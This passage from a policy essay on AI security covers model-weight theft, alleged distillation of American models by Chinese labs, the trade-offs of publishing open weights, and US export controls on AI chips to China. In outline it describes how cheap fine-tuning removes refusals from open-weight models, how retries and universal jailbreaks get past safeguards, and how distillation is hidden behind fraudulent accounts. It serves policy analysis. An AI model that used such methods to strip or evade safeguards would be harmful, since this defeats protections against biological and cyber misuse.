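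The firm buys only the first two upgrades, because the special hardware would cost it $100 million a year and save it $40 million. When everyone's losses count, the hardware saves four times its cost, so it is worth buying. The isolated data centre costs more than it saves even by that measure, so the public interest doesn't justify it. A government could get the firm to install the hardware by requiring it, or by paying the firm a little over $60 million a year towards it.

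In this example, the firm would still remove seven of the ten percentage points of risk without any government pressure, because it wants to protect its trade secrets. That motive is strongest against a thief who would sell a competing product. The state most fears theft by a foreign intelligence service that would use the weights to plan cyberattacks. The firm has the least reason to guard against that kind of theft, because it might not lose any customers.

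Strong security also takes time, which a firm in a race may value more than money. RAND found that SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do. The experts disagreed most about measures that would slow people down, such as cutting the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens. A firm that accepts such delays alone may fall behind its competitors, even if every firm would prefer that they all accept the delays.

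### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires no break-in, because the copier trains their own model on a stronger model's answers to ordinary requests. Answers that include the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable, because the new model can learn the method as well as the result. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

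Even SL5 storage would not prevent distillation, because distillation uses answers that the developer deliberately sends to customers. Commercial interest works against protection here, since each new customer brings revenue but may also be copying the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Restricting access to all its models in this way would protect them well but wreck its business.

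Distillation matters for catastrophic risk because safeguards do not automatically pass to the copy. Anthropic says that in its experiments, distilled models gained dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. A developer could add new safeguards to a distilled model, but would have to choose to. If it then published the weights, anyone could remove those safeguards.

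### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

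The figures grew during the year. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of distillation in a letter that Reuters saw. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in China's state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote that Alibaba had not answered their request for comment, and quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". By September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges and Moonshot's at over 23 million. It counted 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, 3.4 million by Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) in 17 days, and 400,000 by Xiaomi in 20 days. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for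 training.

These numbers come from a company that competes with the accused and wants tighter export controls on China. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by an American think tank concerned with technological competition, describes the earlier figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also warns against reading too much into the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then widened to about nine by November 2025. Chinese engineers made real advances of their own in that time. The index cannot separate those advances from the effects of copying, and neither can a count of exchanges, which does not show how much a model learned from them.

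American officials have backed the central charge. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a huge scale. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

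The advisory has at least one mistake in its dates. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and both American models became available only after the middle of that year. The error doesn't refute the broader accusation, but it is a reason to want to see the underlying evidence.

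China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported the next day. The ministry described distillation as common practice, said American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The commerce ministry has a point that distillation is common, but the Americans were complaining about copying on a huge scale through disguised access, and the commerce ministry's statement did not address the fraudulent accounts.

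### What governments have required

The US advisory recommended, but did not require, that companies detect suspicious use, subtly alter answers to suspected copiers and share intelligence with one another. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation.

Congress had considered going further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of distillation attackers, without objection. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reported two criticisms of the bill. Its definition relied on companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change, and its evidence rules might let the government blacklist a firm based only on a competitor's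 claims. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill. A separate bipartisan bill would direct NIST to write guidance against distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

The US government has also left the security of model weights largely to the companies. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights, but the next administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. Some of the firmest duties come from civilian lawmakers. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings that house them. A California law in force since January 2026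 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Neither law requires developers to be able to withstand an attack that a major state makes a top priority.

Governments can also prosecute thieves, which firms cannot do. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software while pursuing ventures in China. The files did not contain model weights, but this kind of know-how is even harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee can pass on some valuable techniques in a brief conversation. A conviction may deter other employees, but it cannot recover what was copied, and spies who never enter the country have little reason to fear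 a trial.

Security agencies' preferences on protecting model weights serve safety better than firms' do, because agencies want protection against the attackers that firms have the least reason to resist. A government that acted on this preference would lower the risk of catastrophic misuse, and the preference should last as long as the rivalry between states does. But agencies want to protect only their own side's weights. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber-operations in 2011, and agencies that want American weights secured would presumably also want a copy of China's.

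### The price of tight security

A laboratory at SL4 puts leak prevention ahead of its other goals, including safety research. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need its weights, and outside testers need generous access to find dangerous behaviour. Controlled interfaces can preserve some of that work. But if only a few dozen people can examine a powerful model, fewer people can notice that it is unsafe or that its owners are misusing it to gain power.

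Measures against distillation have a similar drawback. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the transcripts less useful for training a copy but also gives outside researchers less to examine when they check whether the model reasons honestly. If companies follow the federal advice to alter the answers they give suspected copiers, a researcher who runs thousands of repetitive tests could be mistaken for one and unknowingly publish results from a degraded model. For much the same reason, critics of the House bill wanted it to explicitly protect safety research.

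Safeguards against misuse can also help prevent copying. Anthropic says that Zhipu's staff tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. The safeguards worked, but copiers blocked by one laboratory may turn to a less careful competitor.

### Whether protection slows a race

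The safety argument for protecting a lead is that it gives the leading laboratory time to test its models. A laboratory that is a year ahead could use three months for testing and still be ahead, but not if a rival can steal the model as soon as training ends. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase years of advantage and make a race worse.

However, better protection could do harm if frontier AI is already advancing too fast, by making it more profitable to move faster. If a competitor can cheaply copy each new model, a firm earns less by building it and may invest less in developing more advanced ones. A sponsor of the bill on NIST guidance told CyberScoop that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

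Protection seems to slow companies trailing the leaders. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, and new limits on overseas computing could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost that computing entirely. These accounts came from unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.AI meanwhile released a smaller model that it said performed as well as much larger ones. The evidence so far points to delays of months rather than years. Such a delay lowers the overall risk only if the leaders use some of it for testing and repairs, which none of these measures requires.

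## Publishing model weights openly

Some developers publish their models' weights, while others spend heavily to protect theirs. Anyone can download published weights, including criminals, foreign armies, universities and hospitals. Challengers to the leading laboratories tend to favour publication because it wins them users. Governments want to keep dangerous abilities from rivals, but they also want the world to build on their own country's models. Publication has probably added little to the risk of catastrophe so far, but that would change if a developer published a model that greatly helped amateurs to make a biological weapon.

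### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes all of these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. Anyone can copy the weights, share them and run them on their own computer, where nobody else sees the requests.

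Safeguards trained into a model's weights are easy to remove. A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone who has the weights can eliminate most of the refusals by training the model a little further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

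Testers have often been able to get recent open-weight models to attempt hacking and other risky tasks without retraining them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but complied after a few more attempts. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks from the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but pointed out that people who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust.

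Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both companies can still repair their models.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start is a safeguard that lasts longer. In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI filtered texts on biological threats out of a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied with a request. Hacking knowledge would be harder to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

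### What everyone else gains

Outside researchers can study an open-weight model directly, as AISI does in some of its safety work. Users can run the model without sending data to its developer, and the developer cannot later change or discontinue their copy. An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones.

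Open weights also help people defend their computers. The model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer to adapt.

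*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, lists an experiment that shows how little time defenders may have. Firefox's programmers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and produced working attacks for about $1,000 each. The experiment does not show that attackers will always win, because software makers could deliver updates faster and use the same models to look for flaws first.

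Publishing weights may reduce catastrophic risk mostly by making it harder for a small group to seize power. A firm or government with the only capable models could deny them to its opponents, whereas published weights give those opponents tools that are nearly as good. The opponents would still need computers to run the models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a home computer has. A government that controlled the data centres would therefore keep much of its advantage at first. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

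### Who profits from free models

Any company with enough chips can offer an open-weight model to customers, so competition between hosting companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model did noticeably worse, but many customers do not need the best. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had raised Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. A challenger that publishes its weights gives up income it might never have earned, but it gains users and forces the leaders to justify their prices.

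Chip makers gain from the extra users too, and Nvidia signed the July 2026 letter against early restrictions on open weights. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces and can install an open-weight model on a customer's closed network, also signed. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the signatories told policymakers restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems.

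Chinese firms have another reason to publish. Foreign customers who would hesitate to send their data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on their own machines. That also spares the developer the cost of the chips, which American export controls have made scarce. According to an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, foreign users who test and adapt a model also do free research for its developer and come to rely on Chinese standards.

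These incentives weaken as a firm catches up with the leaders. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released its closed model GPT-5. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, gpt-oss-120b scored 141 and GPT-5 scored 150. Meta published the weights of its Llama models when it was challenging OpenAI, but in April 2026 it released its much stronger Muse Spark as a closed service. Meta still signed the July letter, so a firm can support openness while keeping its best model closed.

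Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, replies that this misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, free models could slow the race, as cheap copying might. But a leading developer losing customers to a free model may also rush to release its next one.

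### Washington's two aims

The US government has been reluctant to restrict open weights under both parties. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Its July 2024 report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence on the marginal risk and prepare to act if the danger grew. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted published weights from its planned controls, so a firm that might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could have published them for everyone without one.

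The Trump administration went further and promoted open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said they could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value". It let developers decide whether to release their models openly but promised a supportive environment for doing so. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of the controls on AI chips. The government thus wanted to deny rivals the hardware while persuading the world to build on American models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that governments promoting openness have left its risks largely unaddressed.

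In August 2026 the White House told AI companies how it would test frontier models before release under a voluntary scheme. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. Xinhua, citing American media, said the tests would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials might include open models after a leap in ability. The exemption had some logic, because open models were months behind closed ones, and tests on closed models should already have revealed what open ones could do. But testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them once their weights are published.

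Some officials suggested export controls on Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and industry campaigned against the idea. A commentary in Tech Policy Press agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea but said this did not mean developers of open models should be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. According to Zhou, by mid-October Washington had settled for banning some government purchases of Chinese models and supporting American open-weight ones.

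The usual national-security argument for openness is about influence. The *Just Security* essay argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would shift the spread of open AI towards Chinese models. That may well be true, and it matters to the United States. Which country's models spread matters less for misuse, because a terrorist can use a free American model as easily as a free Chinese one, though it could matter more if one country's developers took greater care over what their models learned.

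### China's draft export controls

China's policy may matter more than America's here, because Chinese firms now publish the strongest open-weight models. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A firm would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Public comment closed on 15 November.

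Rong (2026) explained in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang* that the restrictions would apply to a large language model if it met any one of several conditions, including training with at least 10^26 operations, having at least 2 trillion weights, or ranking among the world's ten most capable. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceed 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

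In practice, the draft would exempt most of these models because it excludes technology that is already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it would not qualify. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, so developers could export them almost immediately after reporting them. Firms have had to register such exports since the day of the announcement. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases.

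The commerce ministry gave safety as its first reason, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with its spokesperson. It warned that AI able to generate malicious code could endanger everyone if it reached non-state groups, and said AI must stay under human control. The draft would ban exports of that technology. But a general-purpose model may be able to write malicious code even though nobody built it to do so. For such models, the draft makes it easier to publish the weights worldwide than to install them for one foreign customer, although a firm can retrieve an installed copy more easily than a published one.

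The state also has an interest in keeping valuable companies Chinese. Rong traces part of the policy to Manus, a maker of AI agents that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. China blocked the sale in April 2026. Publishing weights openly conflicts less with that interest, because it spreads Chinese technology without handing over the company that makes it.

Beijing's support for openness may not last. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Leaders of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* suggests the consensus for openness may be less durable than they think. A state, like a firm, gains most from openness while it is behind, and has more worth withholding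 as it catches up.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay between a closed model and an open one of equal ability gives defenders time to prepare. Estimates of its length vary with the ability measured and the method used. CAISI does not give its result in months, so the delays in its rows below are measured from the release dates of the closed models it judged similar to GLM-5.2.

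| Estimate by | Open models | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
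| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

For its four-month figure, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the delay is six months. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers have not seen, and closed laboratories sometimes do not release their best models. AISI's figures may slightly overstate the delay, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models.

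AISI's hardest published test simulated a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a company network with no active defenders. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. CAISI's full assessment also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, an open model should match the hacking ability of April 2026's Mythos Preview by about the end of that year. AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability. Some companies need more than half a year to replace vulnerable software, so they would still be exposed even if the delay stayed the same.

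### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology is harder to judge from a written test, because a person can know the right procedure and still fail to carry it out in the lab. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 novices tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

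The AI made no significant difference to completing the core set of tasks. About 5.2 per cent of those with AI finished it, against 6.6 per cent of those without. Only nine people finished in total, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. A value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

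The trial is reassuring about models that anyone can already download. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 152 on Epoch AI's general index, slightly above the 147 scored by two leading closed models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the index does not measure how much a model helps in a laboratory, and the trial provides little evidence about the much stronger models released since. The trial also tested novices, and a trained biologist with bad intentions might get more help from the same model.

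### Where the balance turns

The best argument for publishing weights is that each release adds little danger when similar models are already available, while helping researchers and defenders everywhere. If one country forbids its firms to publish, users can switch to another country's models. A ban in every country would leave the most powerful tools with a few firms and governments.

The best argument against publishing model weights is that a developer cannot take them back if it later discovers a dangerous ability. If it instead waits six months and finds the model safe, it can still publish and loses only six months of benefits. In the meantime, outside researchers and defenders can get some of those benefits through supervised access. But waiting is also dangerous if a small group uses the delay to gain power that it won't give back.

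An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments combine. Suppose that without AI, the yearly chance that somebody deliberately starts a deadly pandemic is 1 in 1,000, and that publishing strong models lowers the chance of other catastrophes by 2 in 1,000, mainly by making power harder to seize. Publishing a model that triples the chance of a pandemic would add 2 in 1,000, which cancels out the benefit. A model that raises the chance by half would add only 0.5 in 1,000, so publishing it would make the world safer overall, while one that multiplies the chance by ten would add 9 in 1,000 and make the world much more dangerous.

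Hong and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this kind of multiplier, but their estimate of 1.4 is for single tasks. If an attack needed three such tasks in a row and each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would become about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The trial did not find such an improvement over the whole set of tasks. If a repeat with current models did find one, that would be a strong reason to stop publishing models of that strength.

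The balance should turn against open release at a lower level of ability for biology than for hacking. Software makers can fix a flaw within days, though users may take much longer to install the update, and most cyberattacks fall far short of mass death. A new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and many people can die before it arrives. For hacking, the balance would turn when a model could break into well-defended power or water systems by itself, faster than their owners could repair them. Published tests do not show an open-weight model at either level, but the tests are months old and the models are improving quickly.

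Below those levels, publishing weights, as the challengers preferred, was probably about as safe as withholding them, and perhaps slightly safer because it spread power. Above those levels, withholding them would clearly be safer against misuse. Firms are unlikely to stop publishing at that point for commercial reasons alone, since they gain the new users while the public bears most of the danger. Governments have a more lasting reason to keep such a model from terrorists, but each also wants foreigners to adopt its own country's models. An American ban would leave the strongest Chinese models in circulation, while a Chinese ban would give American developers a chance to win over users of Chinese models. The Nuclear Suppliers Group eased the same problem in the 1970s by getting the main suppliers to refuse the same sales. A similar agreement on weights would have to be in place before anyone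 published the dangerous model.

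## Selling AI chips to China

Nobody can take back a published model, but people still need chips to train a large model or to run one for many users. Two American companies, Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD, design most of the best AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them. Nvidia wanted to sell to China, while many American security officials and members of Congress wanted to keep China from getting the best chips. The US government changed its policy several times between 2022 and 2026, and for part of that time it took a share of the revenue from sales to China. Withholding the best chips was probably the safer policy, but its benefits look smaller and less certain than its supporters suggest.

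### The first controls and the H20

Since October 2022, BIS has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. A law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier models. The first rule applied to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with one another. Nvidia therefore made the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly, and sold it in China until BIS tightened the rule a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, then built on V3 to make R1, which alarmed American investors in January 2025. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculated much more slowly than the H800.

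The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to try to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The rule would have divided the world into tiers with different licensing rules and controlled some model weights. Anthropic supported it and asked for lower limits on how many chips middle-tier buyers could get without a licence. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

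The new administration also reversed itself on the H20, halting exports in April 2025 and allowing them again in July, as Becher recounts in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell their weakened chips in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that export controls had become leverage in trade talks. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the magazine that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation".

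### The H200 and the government's cut

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved customers in China the H200, which performs nearly seven times as many operations per second as the H20. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the deliberations, that Trump saw less risk in the sale because Nvidia's Chinese competitor Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market to overwhelm Huawei. Yet Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) described the H200 as at least a generation ahead of China's best technology. Both statements can be true, because Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them and using more electricity. China's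 disadvantage therefore depends on both the number and the quality of the chips Huawei can make.

That same day, the Justice Department announced arrests in a ring accused of smuggling H200s to China for the Chinese military (The Washington Times, 2025).

The formal rule followed in January 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China, but BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) said that it would consider them case by case. Applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*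 reported two further limits. China could import at most half as many chips as Nvidia sold in the United States, and buyers could not use them for military purposes.

The testing requirement also let the government collect money. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan would have to enter the United States for testing, and a 25 per cent import tariff took effect on the same day as the rule, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). If an H200 costs $30,000, which is a guess, the government would collect $7,500 on each one it approved. Both the government and the seller would therefore lose revenue when a sale was refused.

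Congress was much less keen on the sales. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee that they would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill restricting such exports, against the wishes of the White House, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. The committee's Republican chair had written the bill.

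China's government did not want the chips either, at least at first. A day after the American approval, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and other officials urged technology companies not to buy them, according to press reports cited in DirectIndustry's *The Chip Stalemate* (2026).

### The licence records

Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish those for AI chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export-control law. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies across 21 applications. The two firms had asked to sell more than 3.4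 million, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

The Pentagon lists four of the approved buyers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, as having ties to China's military. It added some buyers to that list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee also alleged that Nvidia had proposed to sell through companies that might be fronts for smuggling. Nvidia replied that its limited shipments were legal and authorised, and AMD said it complied with American export law.

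EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark these entries "Approved, not shipped", so they don't represent completed sales. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified that Nvidia had begun shipping H200s but had sent "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

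Shipments then grew. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products, a family that includes the H200, to China in its fiscal third quarter, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). At the guessed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved by May. Delivering every approved chip at that price would have brought the companies about $26 billion and the government about $6.6 billion.

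### How much training the chips could do

The number of chips means little without an idea of what they can do. For comparison, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, half of them H200s and half MI325Xs. Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. According to a footnote in AMAX's *HPC Datasheet NVIDIA H200* (2024), this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips half the numbers in a calculation when they are zero. Training does not usually use that shortcut, so the relevant rate is half as high, or about 10^15 operations a second. The Associated Press calls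 the MI325X roughly comparable, so the same estimate can be used for both chips.

Large groups of chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed, Tencent's chips together perform

150,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6 × 10^19 operations a second.

At that rate they would take about 1.7 million seconds, or 19 days, to perform 10^26 operations. The table applies the same method to the other buyers that EconoTimes names. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had as many approved chips as Tencent.

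| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 19 days |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 19 days |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 0 | 39 days |
| DiDi | 0 | 75,000 | 39 days |
| Kuaishou | 0 | 75,000 | 39 days |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 0 | 67 days |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0 | About 2 years |

The training time calculated for Tencent is probably too short. Nvidia and AMD chips run different software and are hard to combine in one training run, so Tencent might use only its H200s, and training would then take 39 days. A run of 10^26 operations also wouldn't automatically produce a model as good as Claude, because a less efficient developer needs more operations to get the same result. Still, the licences would have let several Chinese companies attempt training on that scale within a couple of months.

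Kaplan's figure has started an argument about whether counting chips is a good way to control AI. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figure really bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. If a few tens of thousands of chips are enough, governments have to find much smaller groups of them. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. A laboratory also needs many chips beyond those used for the final training run, both for experiments and for serving customers. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage of chips may slow down even a developer that has enough to train one good model.

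### Megaspeed and rented chips

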